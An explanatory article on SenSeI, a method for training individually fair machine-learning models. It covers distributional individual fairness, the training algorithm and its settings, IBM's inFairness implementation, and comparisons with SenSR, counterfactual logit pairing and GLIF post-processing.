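# SenSeI: training individually fair models with sensitive set invariance

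## The fairness requirement that SenSeI enforces

SenSeI, short for Sensitive Set Invariance, is a method for training machine-learning models to give similar people similar outputs. It adds a penalty to the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), which grows when the model gives different outputs to people who should count as similar. Mikhail Yurochkin, of IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and Yuekai Sun, of the University of Michigan, posted the paper in June 2020 and presented it orally at ICLR 2021, a leading machine-learning conference.

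### Group and individual fairness

Formal definitions of fairness for such models come in two broad kinds. Group fairness requires a statistic, such as accuracy or the rate of favourable decisions, to be similar across groups of people. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar individuals similarly.

Most work in the field has used group fairness, which is easier to analyse statistically but can hold even when particular people fare badly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. A strong minority candidate may then lose out to a weaker one, even though the interview rates look right.

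Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on pairs of people instead. In the notation of Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, it reads:

d_Y(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d_X(x, x′) for all x and x′ in X

X is the set of all possible inputs, such as job applications, and x and x′ are any two of them. The model h produces the output h(x) for input x. The output distance d_Y measures how far apart two outputs are. The similarity metric d_X measures how far apart two inputs are, and it is small when two people deserve the same treatment for the task. The Lipschitz constant L is a fixed number that limits how much outputs may differ relative to how different the inputs are. Dwork and colleagues used L = 1 and took the outputs to be probabilities.

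*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family. A metric that ignores family wealth puts them 0.01 apart, but a model gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The outputs differ by 0.2, far more than 0.01, so the model violates the condition.

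Most of the moral judgement in this requirement lies in the choice of d_X. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it. They conceded that in practice it would probably be only society's best current approximation. Two people separated by a small distance may still differ in race or gender, so *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019), the paper on SenSeI's predecessor SenSR, calls them "comparable" rather than similar. SenSeI takes the metric as given, and its authors learned theirs largely from data.

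### From a résumé study to an optimization problem

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes a field experiment that found a violation of this requirement in hiring. The researchers sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés very white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half very African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, so the white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, only they can explain the gap.

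In Dwork's terms, let h be an employer's rule that maps a résumé to 1 (call back) or 0 (do not). If the metric ignores names, a résumé and a copy with only the name changed are at distance 0. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0 for any L, so h must give both the same answer. A single pair with different answers violates the condition.

Yurochkin and Sun treat the experiment as one trial in a larger search. Write T for a rule that replaces each input x with another input T(x). The experimenters in effect picked one such rule, the swap of names, and looked at how the decisions changed. SenSeI's authors let T be any rule at all and ask which one changes the outputs most:

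maximise E[d_Y(h(X), h(T(X)))] over all T, subject to E[d_X(X, T(X))] ≤ ε

E is the average over people X drawn from the population. The constraint keeps the replacements comparable to the originals by limiting the average distance moved to at most ε. In the SenSR paper, Yurochkin and colleagues describe ε as an auditor's budget for moving people around in search of unfair treatment. Changing a detail that the metric ignores uses none of this budget.

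For a yes-or-no decision, the quantity to maximise is the share of people whose decision changes. Yurochkin and Sun equate this with the difference in callback rates, but the two can differ because opposite changes cancel in a difference of rates. In the résumé study, 8.39% of advertisements favoured the white-sounding names and 3.48% favoured the African-American-sounding ones. Some of that is noise, because each employer received different résumés and never the same one under two names. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the model on the same résumé under both names and counting the changed decisions.

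### Why the original condition is hard to test and enforce

Dwork and colleagues showed that, for a fixed list of people, the most useful decision rule that meets their condition can be found by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently. Difficulties arise with a trained model because it must also handle people who were not on the list.

The first difficulty is testing. The condition covers every pair of possible inputs, and a model could violate it only on inputs that have probability zero, which no sample, however large, would reveal. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, also point out that perfect compliance on a training set does not generally carry over to the underlying population.

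Requiring perfect fairness can make accurate learning computationally infeasible. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, Rothblum and Yona constructed a learning task for which a simple linear rule is both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, but any efficient algorithm that must be perfectly fair has an error rate close to one half, about the same as random guessing.

Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) report in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* that, in practice, methods for guaranteeing the condition on every input worked only for neural networks with a few dozen hidden neurons. Training a network with 32 hidden units could take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. Part of that effort goes to inputs that describe no real person, such as their example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan.

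### Distributional individual fairness

Yurochkin and Sun's answer is to replace "for every pair" with an average over the population. They define a quantity R(h), which SenSeI uses as its penalty and which they call the fair regularizer:

R(h) = sup over Π of E_Π[d_Y(h(X), h(X′))], subject to E_Π[d_X(X, X′)] ≤ ε and X ~ P_X

Π is a coupling, a joint probability distribution over pairs (X, X′), where X is a person from the population and X′ is the counterpart matched to that person. A coupling is slightly more flexible than the rule T above because it can match identical people to different counterparts. E_Π[d_Y(h(X), h(X′))] is the average gap between the model's outputs for a person and for their counterpart. "Sup", short for supremum, means the largest value of this average that any permitted coupling can reach or approach.

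Two constraints limit the search. The average distance between people and their counterparts cannot exceed ε, the input tolerance. The first member of each pair must follow P_X, the actual distribution of inputs, so the search cannot inflate the result by filling the population with people the model treats badly. The counterparts need not follow P_X and may be inputs that nobody has ever submitted.

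A model satisfies distributional individual fairness (DIF) with tolerances ε and δ if R(h) ≤ δ. The output tolerance δ is the largest average change in output the user will accept.

Wicker and colleagues also use the name "distributional individual fairness", but for a different quantity. They allow the population itself to shift and then compare each person with the worst counterpart within a fixed distance, so a certificate for one definition does not establish the other. They also swap the symbols, using δ to limit the inputs and ε to limit the outputs.

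### How DIF compares with the original condition

DIF is weaker than Dwork's condition in two ways. It limits outputs only at the chosen scale ε, whereas Dwork's condition applies at every distance. It also limits the average change in output rather than each person's. Suppose that a change of name moves the score of one person in a hundred by a full point and no one else's. That person is enough for the model to fail Dwork's condition, but adds only 0.01 to the average in R(h), so the model can still pass with δ = 0.02.

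DIF is stricter in another respect, because its budget ε is also an average. With ε = 0.1, every person may move a distance of 0.1, or a tenth of them may move a distance of 1 while the rest stay put. Suppose a model's output is constant within a distance of 0.1 of each person but differs by 1 at a distance of 1. A test limited to a distance of 0.1 around each person would detect no violation. The DIF search can move a tenth of the population a distance of 1, which changes the output by at least 0.1 on average, so the model fails for any δ below 0.1.

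This extra strictness appears only in comparison with a test at one fixed distance. If a model meets Dwork's full condition with constant L, its average output change is at most L times the average distance moved, so R(h) ≤ Lε. The model therefore passes DIF whenever δ is at least Lε.

Passing DIF does say something about individuals. Yurochkin and Sun's Proposition 2.3 states that if h satisfies DIF with tolerances ε and δ, then for any τ > 0:

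P(a person has a counterpart within ε whose output differs by τ or more) ≤ δ/τ

The proof matches each person with the counterpart within distance ε whose output differs most. The average distance is then at most ε, so this matching is one of those considered in computing R(h). The average output difference under it is therefore at most R(h), which is at most δ. Because the difference is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches τ for at most a share δ/τ of people.

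With δ = 0.02, at most 20% of people can see an output change of 0.1 or more, and at most 4% a change of 0.5 or more. For changes of 0.02 or more, the bound is 100%, so it is uninformative. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of people see a change of 0.1 or more would require δ = 0.001, which is a demanding target.

The proposition also does not restrict who the affected people are, so all of them could belong to one small minority. Rothblum and Yona accept the same weakness in their relaxation, which lets a small share of randomly drawn pairs break the condition. Their relaxation protects every group that is large enough, but not single individuals or very small groups. DIF is more thorough in one respect, because it searches for each person's worst counterpart instead of relying on a random draw to produce a similar pair.

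Yurochkin and Sun consider DIF a form of individual fairness even though it is an average, because each comparison is between one person and a similar one. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, propose a test that makes this less clear-cut. They argue that any failure of an individual notion should produce finite evidence of unfairness, and that the notion should have a direction, meaning that it registers who is worse off. A single pair of résumés can prove a breach of Dwork's condition but generally not of DIF, since a model can satisfy DIF on average despite how it treats that pair. DIF also has no direction, because a change in someone's favour counts as much as a change against them. It is probably best to treat DIF as a population-level summary of individual comparisons, and to keep those comparisons in case someone asks for an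 explanation.

### What a passing model can still get wrong

R(h) depends on the model and the distribution of inputs, but not on the correct labels. A model that outputs 0 for everyone has R(h) = 0 and so fully satisfies the fairness requirement, even if it is useless. Dwork and colleagues noted the same problem with their own condition, so they paired it with a measure of usefulness. SenSeI likewise adds R(h) to an ordinary training loss.

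The test also misses problems other than low accuracy. Fleisher describes an admissions system that rejects every applicant, and a system for predicting reoffending whose makers raise everyone's risk score by the same amount. Both systems treat similar people similarly, yet the people affected have good grounds to complain. R(h) cannot detect the increase in the second case, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores, and hence R(h), unchanged.

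The size of R(h) also depends on the scale of the outputs. SenSeI's experiments measure output distance as the mean squared difference of the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Halving every logit cuts R(h) to a quarter without changing any predicted class. A value of δ therefore means little unless the user knows the typical spread of the model's scores, and comparing two models on R(h) alone can mislead.

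A low value can also coexist with large differences between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees similar outcomes for two groups only when the groups, taken as a whole, are close together under the metric. If they are far apart, as they might be under a metric based on credit scores, a model can treat them very differently and still satisfy the condition.

Fleisher raises a further objection to the SenSR approach that applies equally to SenSeI when the metric ignores race or gender. A university may decide to give some weight to race to offset unequal access to test preparation. If fairness requires the output to stay the same when race changes, that policy is unfair whatever its merits. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several and should not be the only test of a model. That advice seems right for DIF, so a user should check accuracy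 and outcomes by group alongside R(h), and should decide whether the metric is appropriate before drawing conclusions from a pass.

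## Training a model with SenSeI, step by step

To train a model with SenSeI, the user builds a similarity metric, adds the fair regularizer R(h) to an ordinary training loss, and then runs a training loop. The loop searches for similar inputs that get different outputs and adjusts the model to bring those outputs closer together.

### Step 1: build the similarity metric

Yurochkin and Sun use a metric of the same form in all their experiments:

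d_X(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′), with Σ = I − P

Each input x is a list of numbers, such as a row of a table or an embedding (a language model's numerical representation of a text). Some directions in the input space are sensitive, such as the shift from "he" to "she", and changes along them should not affect the metric. The matrix P projects onto the sensitive subspace, which these directions span. Σ therefore removes the sensitive part of the difference between two inputs, and d_X is the squared length of what remains. If the first of two coordinates is sensitive, inputs that differ by 3 in the first and by 0.2 in the second are at distance 0.2² = 0.04.

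The experiments use three methods for finding the sensitive directions. The first is for a classifier that flags toxic online comments. Yurochkin and Sun swap 25 identity words within the training comments, so that "Some people are gay" also yields "Some people are straight" and "Some people are muslim". The language model BERT turns each version into an embedding of 768 numbers. They then extract the directions with FACE, an algorithm introduced in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020). FACE subtracts from each embedding the average of its group (a comment and its altered copies), which cancels the content that the versions share. It then applies a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most, and keeps the top 25 as the sensitive directions.

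The second recipe is for a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. It swaps male and female pronouns, so "He went to law school" becomes "She went to law school". Each group now has only two members, so FACE reduces to a singular value decomposition of the differences between original and swapped embeddings. Yurochkin and Sun again keep 25 directions.

To predict from tabular data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they reuse three directions from the SenSR paper. Two are the columns for gender and race. The third is the vector of weights from a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other columns, and it covers features that jointly reveal gender. Race has no such vector, so the metric still counts differences in features that correlate with race. Yurochkin and colleagues note that this approach needs the sensitive attribute only for learning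 the metric, and only for a small part of the training data.

FACE works well when the members of a group differ only in sensitive ways. If they also differ in relevant ways, FACE may treat a relevant direction as sensitive, and more data does not remove the resulting bias. Mukherjee and colleagues bound this bias by 1/(q − 1), where q is the variance along the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variance from everything else. The bound is 0.1 when q = 11 and 1 when q = 2. A bound of 1 is uninformative because the error in Σ cannot exceed 1 when the number of directions is correct.

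Their alternative, EXPLORE, learns Σ from people's judgements of whether two inputs are comparable. It models the probability of a "yes" as 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the distance between the inputs, so the probability is 1 at distance 0 and about 0.54 at distance 1. The algorithm picks the Σ that makes the collected answers most likely. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when inputs fall into clean groups, as with people's names, and EXPLORE when people disagree about what is comparable.

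### What word swaps miss

Both text metrics rely on word swaps. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* that such swaps capture too little of what people consider similar. Swaps require a precompiled word list and cannot express changes that take more than replacing single terms. They can also go wrong in context, as when "white house" becomes "black house", or when "It is so old", said of a film, becomes "It is so gay", which is toxic where the original was not.

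To widen the range, the researchers altered comments from a large moderation dataset in three ways. They swapped words from a longer list, trained a style-transfer model to replace the parts of a comment that reveal a demographic group, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite comments about one group to be about another. They then showed crowdworkers 720 pairs, 240 from each method. For this test, they took the word swaps from the older list of 50 identity terms. Nine workers judged each pair, mainly on whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other.

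The majority answered yes for 97.5% of the word-swap pairs, 96.2% of the style-transfer pairs and 93.7% of the GPT-3 pairs. Bad swaps therefore seem to be rare, at least for the three contrasts studied (male and female, Christian and Muslim, black and white). The larger problem is that word swaps don't cover all the relevant ways a text can change. Dorner and colleagues trained classifiers with counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), which penalizes differences between a model's outputs on a text and on an altered copy. A classifier trained on swaps of the 50 terms gave the same answer to both members of 98.3% of word-swap pairs, but only 86.3% of style-transfer pairs. For a classifier trained on style-transfer pairs, the figures were 95.3% and 95.4%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rates of all classes, was 85.9%, compared with 87.0% for the classifier trained on swaps.

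The remedy is to train on pairs from all three methods, after a filter has removed those that people would not treat alike. The filter is a classifier trained on 5,490 human judgements. On separate pairs that people had judged to deserve equal treatment, consistency was 92.8% after training on the 50 terms, 95.8% with the longer word list, 96.5% with all three methods and 97.4% with the filter added. The margins of error are about one percentage point, so most of the gain came from the longer list. At the setting used for training, the filter caught only 28.6% of the pairs it should have removed.

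Dorner and colleagues did not train with SenSeI. Its metric ignores whole directions, so it may cover some changes that are on no list, but those directions still come from the listed swaps. A user could give FACE the more varied pairs instead, since it accepts any group of comparable texts. This risks the bias described above, because workers found the content preserved in 88% of their answers about word swaps but only 78–79% for the other two methods. Better pairs would also not solve the "so gay" problem, because Σ is the same for every text and cannot make an exception where the identity word is itself the insult.

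### Step 2: write the objective as an average

With the metric in place, SenSeI looks for the model h that minimises

L(h) + ρR(h)

L(h) is the average of an ordinary loss ℓ, such as a measure of classification error, and ρ sets the weight of the fair regularizer R(h).

Neural networks normally learn from minibatches, small random samples of the training data. This works because the loss is an average over examples, so a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of it. R(h) is not such an average because its budget ε is shared across the whole population, so how far one person's input may move depends on how much of the budget everyone else uses.

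Yurochkin and Sun's Theorem 2.4 removes the difficulty by replacing the shared budget with a price λ per unit of distance:

R(h) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[r_λ(h, X)] }

r_λ(h, X) = sup over x′ of { d_Y(h(X), h(x′)) − λ d_X(X, x′) }

"Inf", short for infimum, is the smallest value the expression can reach or approach, the opposite of "sup". The second line is a separate search for each person to find the counterpart x′ with the largest output change after subtracting a penalty for the move.

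For any matching of people to counterparts that stays within the budget, the average output change equals the average net gain plus λ times the average distance. The average net gain is at most E[r_λ] and the average distance is at most ε, so the average output change is at most λε + E[r_λ]. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on R(h), and the bound equals R(h) at the best λ. The proof of this equality uses the fact that the search over matchings is a linear program, for which equality holds if some matching leaves part of the budget unused. Matching everyone to themselves does so whenever ε is above zero. The theorem also requires d_Y − λd_X to be continuous in the two inputs.

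Substituting this form into the objective gives

minimise E[ ℓ(Y, h(X)) + ρ(λε + r_λ(h, X)) ] over h and λ ≥ 0

This is an average over individual examples, so minibatches work again.

### Step 3: run the training loop

Algorithm 1 in the SenSeI paper repeats four operations:

1. Draw a minibatch of examples.
2. For each input x, search by gradient ascent for the x′ that maximises d_Y(h(x), h(x′)) − λd_X(x, x′). Gradient ascent repeatedly moves x′ a small step in the direction that raises this quantity fastest.
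3. Compute D, the average distance d_X between the inputs and their worst-case counterparts, and replace λ with max{0, λ − ηρ(ε − D)}, where η is the step size.
4. Change the model's weights by one gradient step that lowers the average of ℓ + ρd_Y, with the counterparts held fixed.

The user chooses ε and ρ. A larger ε lets the search move further in directions that the metric counts. A larger ρ makes the model trade more accuracy for smaller output differences, and setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary training. In principle, λ needs no tuning, because the loop raises it when the search moves further than ε allows and lowers it when the search moves less.

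In a constructed example, the model is h = 2s + x, where s is a sensitive attribute equal to 0 or 1 and x is any real number. The metric ignores s, so the input distance is the squared change in x. The output distance is the squared change in h, and ε = 0.1.

The worst case flips s for everyone, which uses none of the budget and changes the output by 2. It then shifts x by t in the same direction, making the output distance (2 + t)². Spreading the budget evenly maximizes the average distance, so t = √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and R(h) = 2.316² ≈ 5.36.

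In the dual form, each person's search maximises (2 + t)² − λt². For λ above 1 the answer is t = 2/(λ − 1), and the upper bound on R(h) comes to 0.1λ + 4 + 4/(λ − 1). Three values of λ show how the loop behaves:

| λ | Shift t | Distance used, t² | Upper bound on R(h) | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.50 | rises |
| 7.32 | 0.316 | 0.10 | 5.36 | none |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5.50 | falls |

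The bound is lowest at λ = 7.32, where it equals R(h) and the search uses exactly the budget. If λ is 1 or less, the penalty stays below the gain however large the shift, so the best shift is infinite. In practice, the search stops after a fixed number of steps with the shift far over budget, so λ rises.

The weight update then acts mainly on the sensitive attribute, s. The model is h = as + bx, with a = 2 and b = 1. At the worst case, the gradient of the output distance is about 4.63 for a and 1.46 for b, so the penalty has a stronger effect on a than on b. If training brings a to 0, R(h) drops to 0.1b². It reaches zero only if b does too, because a positive ε also penalizes the use of legitimate features. Setting ε = 0 would limit the penalty to the use of s.

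The example depends on s being either 0 or 1. In an embedding, no value of λ limits how far the search can move along a sensitive direction. If the output keeps changing along that direction, only the number and size of the search steps limit the result. The training penalty therefore depends on these settings as well as on ε.

### Published settings

Yurochkin and Sun chose their settings by grid search on a separate split of the data. As in SenSR, their method moves inputs in two stages, first only within the sensitive subspace and then in all directions.

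| Task | ρ | ε | Sensitive-subspace search | Search in all directions | Minibatch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5 | 0 | 10 steps of 0.1 | none | 256 |
| Biographies | 5 | 0.1 | 50 steps of 0.1 | 10 steps of 0.01 | 504 |
| Income | 40 | 0.01 | 50 steps of 5 | 50 steps of 0.001 | 1,000 |

For toxic comments, ε = 0 and there is no second stage, so no move is penalized and λ has no effect. The definition of distributional individual fairness and the proof of Theorem 2.4 both require a positive ε, so neither covers this setting, but the procedure still makes sense as a search over sensitive changes alone.

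The values of ρ do not transfer easily to other tasks, because the right weight depends on the scale of the logits and of the loss. Yurochkin and colleagues offer some guidance from SenSR on the size of the search steps. Steps in the sensitive subspace that are too small may leave unfairness in place, while large ones did not seem to hurt. Steps in all directions should be smaller than ε, because steps that are too large can stop the model from learning its original task. The researchers always used ε/10 for these, as the table shows.

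All three experiments used a step size η of 0.00001 for the weights. Algorithm 1 uses the same η for λ, which would change λ far too slowly. In the example above, with ρ = 5, λ would rise from 5 by only 0.0000075 per minibatch. An implementation needs a separate, faster rule for updating λ.

### IBM's training code

IBM's inFairness package, written for the neural-network library PyTorch, has such a rule, and it departs from the paper in other ways too. In IBM's *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensei*, λ starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.00001. After each search, the code adds to λ the quantity

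(D − ε) · max(D, ε) / min(D, ε)

The rule uses neither η nor ρ. In the example, it would move λ from 5 to 5.375 and from 11 to 10.85, much faster than Algorithm 1 does. It can also overshoot. If λ started at 1 and the search shifted x by 2, the distance would be 4, forty times the budget, and λ would jump to 157. It would fall to about 96 after the next minibatch and then keep falling.

The rule divides by ε when D is above ε, and by D when D is below ε. The paper sets ε = 0 for toxic comments, so the rule divides by zero as soon as D is positive. PyTorch then makes λ infinite instead of raising an error, and the next search produces undefined values that spread to the loss and the weights. A small positive ε avoids this.

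IBM's code also searches differently, moving all coordinates at once with a single step size and no separate stage for the sensitive subspace. It starts from the original input plus random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 in each coordinate. Some noise is necessary because the squared output difference has a gradient of zero at the original input, so a search that began exactly there would never move. In a BERT embedding, with 25 of 768 directions removed, this noise amounts to an average squared distance of about 2.5, which is 25 times the budget of 0.1 that Yurochkin and Sun used for biographies. The search has to undo most of it to get within that budget. The noise range is a setting of the search class, but the SenSeI class does not pass it on, so changing it means editing the code.

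The usage example in the inFairness README sets ρ = 1, ε = 0.001 and 100 search steps of size 0.1. That step size is 100 times ε, whereas the SenSR guidance for moves in all directions would give 0.0001. The example also passes a learning rate, lr, that the SenSeI class does not accept, so the code fails until the user deletes that argument.

AIF360, IBM's broader fairness toolkit, wraps the same class in the interface of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The user supplies the network, the loss, both distances, ρ, ε and the search settings, then calls a fit method. According to the documentation, the validation loss leaves out the fairness penalty and should not be used to decide when to stop training. A user who wants to stop early has to compute the penalty on held-out data separately.

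## Choosing between SenSeI, SenSR and other methods

SenSeI builds on SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), which uses the same similarity metric and a nearly identical training loop. SenSR penalizes high loss on similar inputs, whereas SenSeI penalizes differences between their outputs. As a result, SenSR enforces accuracy more strictly and is harder to adjust. Both methods require a similarity metric, access to the model's weights and a model with usable gradients, so a user who lacks any of these needs another method.

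### The Wasserstein distance and robust optimization

SenSR relies on a measure of how far apart two datasets are. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution of people into another by moving them one by one:

W(P, Q) = inf over Π of E_Π[c(Z, Z′)]

Z is a person from P, with an input X and a label Y, and Z′ is the person from Q matched to them. Π ranges over all ways of matching P to Q, and c is the cost of moving Z to Z′. If the lowest-cost matching moves a tenth of the people at a cost of 1 each, then W(P, Q) = 0.1.

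SenSR defines the distance from x to x′ as d_X(x, x′) if the label stays the same, and infinity if it changes. Moves along sensitive directions have distance 0, so a set of résumés is at distance 0 from the same set with every name swapped. Datasets a finite distance apart have the same share of each label, because moving between them changes no one's label.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst dataset in a neighbourhood of the observed one. Some versions only reweight the people already in the data. A Wasserstein neighbourhood also allows inputs that nobody submitted, and Yurochkin and colleagues chose it because its cost can encode which people are comparable. SenSR solves

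minimise over h: sup over P of E_P[ℓ(Y, h(X))], subject to W(P, P_n) ≤ ε

where P_n is the training data and ℓ is the ordinary loss.

### High loss or different outputs

As with SenSeI, duality turns this into a separate search for each person. The two loops then differ as follows:

| | SenSR | SenSeI |
|---|---|---|
| The search picks x′ to maximise | ℓ(y, h(x′)) − λd_X(x, x′) | d_Y(h(x), h(x′)) − λd_X(x, x′) |
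| The weight update lowers | the loss at x′ | the loss at x, plus ρ times the output distance between x and x′ |
| The user sets | ε | ε and ρ |

Both loops adjust λ in essentially the same way, and both borrow from adversarial training, a defence against inputs that an attacker has altered imperceptibly. Adversarial training fits the model to the altered copy of each example that gives the highest loss, keeping the original label. SenSR does the same, but measures alterations with the similarity metric, so a large change along a sensitive direction counts as small. Consistent outputs are a by-product of low loss on these altered copies in SenSR, whereas SenSeI targets consistency directly.

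If the loss changes by at most K per unit of output distance, similar outputs have similar losses, and moving people within the budget ε raises the average loss by at most K · R(h). SenSeI's experiments use squared distance, for which the bound involves the square root of R(h) instead.

The reverse does not hold. For example, an occupation classifier might be given two versions of a surgeon's biography, one with "he" and one with "she". It assigns "surgeon" a probability of 0.4 in both, but puts the other 0.6 on "physician" in the first version and on "nurse" in the second. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it is the same for both versions. SenSeI would therefore penalize the difference, but SenSR would not.

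### What happens when the data are biased

A constructed example shows how differently the methods behave when the labels depend on a sensitive attribute s. Half the people have s = 0 and label y = 0, and the other half have s = 1 and y = 1. The metric excludes s because it is sensitive. The model is h = c + as, the loss and the output distance are both squared differences, and ε = 0.

For a given a, the best constant is c = (1 − a)/2, which leaves an average loss of (1 − a)²/4. Flipping s changes the output by a, so R(h) = a². SenSeI therefore minimises

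(1 − a)²/4 + ρa²

and the solution is a = 1/(1 + 4ρ). SenSR flips s but keeps the label. This increases each person's error from (1 − a)/2 to (1 + a)/2, so its objective is (1 + a)²/4 for a between 0 and 1. The minimum is at a = 0.

| Method | a | Output for s = 0 | Output for s = 1 | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenSeI, ρ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
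| SenSeI, ρ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| SenSR, ε = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SenSR has no milder setting, because ε cannot go below 0 and a larger ε only adds more datasets to the neighbourhood. The result also does not depend on squared loss. For any convex loss, the larger of the losses on a person's two versions is at least the loss at the average of the two outputs. Averaging a model's outputs over s therefore never raises SenSR's objective at ε = 0, so at least one of the best models ignores s.

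Yurochkin and Sun found the same contrast with a small neural network on synthetic two-dimensional data. Points on the same horizontal line counted as similar but could have different labels. As ρ rose, SenSeI's decision boundary passed through intermediate shapes before the bias disappeared. SenSR's boundary was horizontal even at ε = 0.

SenSeI has intermediate settings only because flipping s changes the output by a limited amount. If s could take any value, R(h) would be infinite for every nonzero a, and any positive ρ would force a = 0 as well. With embeddings, the trade-off therefore depends partly on the search settings.

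### When SenSR is the better choice

SenSR's stricter objective has the advantage that its worst-case loss reflects both accuracy and consistency. A useless constant model passes SenSeI's fairness test, but SenSR's fairness definition requires the worst-case loss to be at most δ. In the example, the constant output of 0.5 meets this only if δ is at least 0.25. Detecting such a model requires checking the worst-case loss itself, because the certificate that Yurochkin and colleagues propose uses the gap between worst-case and ordinary loss, which is also zero for a constant model.

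SenSR suits tasks in which the sensitive detail should have no influence and removing that influence lowers accuracy only slightly. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to label words as positive or negative and then applied it to people's names. SenSR cut the average score gap between white and African-American names from 7.01 to 0.30, while accuracy on ordinary words fell from 95% to 94%. SenSeI is better when the user has to decide how much accuracy to give up, or when the whole output matters, not just the probability of the correct answer.

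A simpler option is to delete the sensitive directions from the inputs and train as usual. Moving an input along those directions then cannot change the model's prediction, but other features may still reveal the sensitive attribute. In the income task, Yurochkin and colleagues swapped "husband" and "wife" in the inputs, which changed the prediction for about 13% of people with deletion and 7% with SenSR.

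### Counterfactual logit pairing for listed word swaps

When a user can list word swaps but has no metric, counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) is the natural choice. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for classifiers of toxic comments. If a comment contains a word from the list, CLP replaces it with another listed word at random. It then adds the difference between the two outputs to the loss, with a weight that plays the same role as ρ.

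CLP takes less compute than SenSeI. It runs the model once more on the altered text, whereas the published SenSeI settings take 10 gradient steps for each comment and 60 for each biography. CLP also suits a user who is still training the language model that produces the embeddings, because it compares outputs on two texts. SenSeI's metric is learned for one fixed embedding, so the user would have to relearn it as the embedding changed.

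CLP covers fewer cases than SenSeI because it can alter only texts that contain a listed word, and it tries one random swap where SenSeI searches for the worst change. If the metric puts a text and its altered copies at distance 0, random swapping is one of the matchings over which R(h) takes the maximum, so CLP's average penalty cannot exceed R(h). That penalty may be small even when R(h) is large.

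Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the classifier's prediction. Garg and colleagues considered leaving toxic comments out of the penalty, which handles many such cases, but a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when "black" is replaced with "white". CLP users can exempt individual texts, which SenSeI's metric does not allow. Yurochkin and Sun did not use CLP on the income data because it is unclear what a counterfactual would be there. For example, changing only the gender column could produce a woman who is still listed as a husband.

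### Post-processing when the model cannot be retrained

Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, correct a model's outputs and leave its weights alone. Their method, Graph Laplacian Individual Fairness (GLIF), needs only the outputs and a graph that links similar people. The links can come from a similarity metric or from human judgements. GLIF picks new outputs f to minimise

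Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + μ · ½ Σ Wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the original output for person i, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between persons i and j, and μ is the weight on fairness. The first sum keeps the new outputs close to the old ones, and the second pulls the outputs of linked people together. Suppose two nearly identical applicants have scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and are linked with strength 1 to each other and to no one else. The gap between their scores shrinks from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 2μ), so with μ = 1 their new scores are about 0.83 and 0.77.

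GLIF directly constrains only pairs of people who are linked, while Dwork and colleagues' condition constrains every pair. On a test with 757 words and names, GLIF took less than a tenth of a second, while enforcing the condition on all pairs took seven minutes and gave worse accuracy for the same fairness. A variant, GLIF-NRW, weights sparse and dense regions of the data equally, which Petersen and colleagues expect to make it less likely to overlook a small subset of people.

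They also compare GLIF with SenSeI on the two text tasks from the SenSeI paper. Prediction consistency is the share of test inputs whose predicted class stays the same across all their counterfactuals.

| Method | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency | Toxic comments: balanced accuracy | Toxic comments: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.846 | 0.942 | 0.809 | 0.614 |
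| SenSeI | 0.843 | 0.977 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| GLIF | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
| GLIF-NRW | 0.834 | 0.988 | 0.803 | 0.844 |

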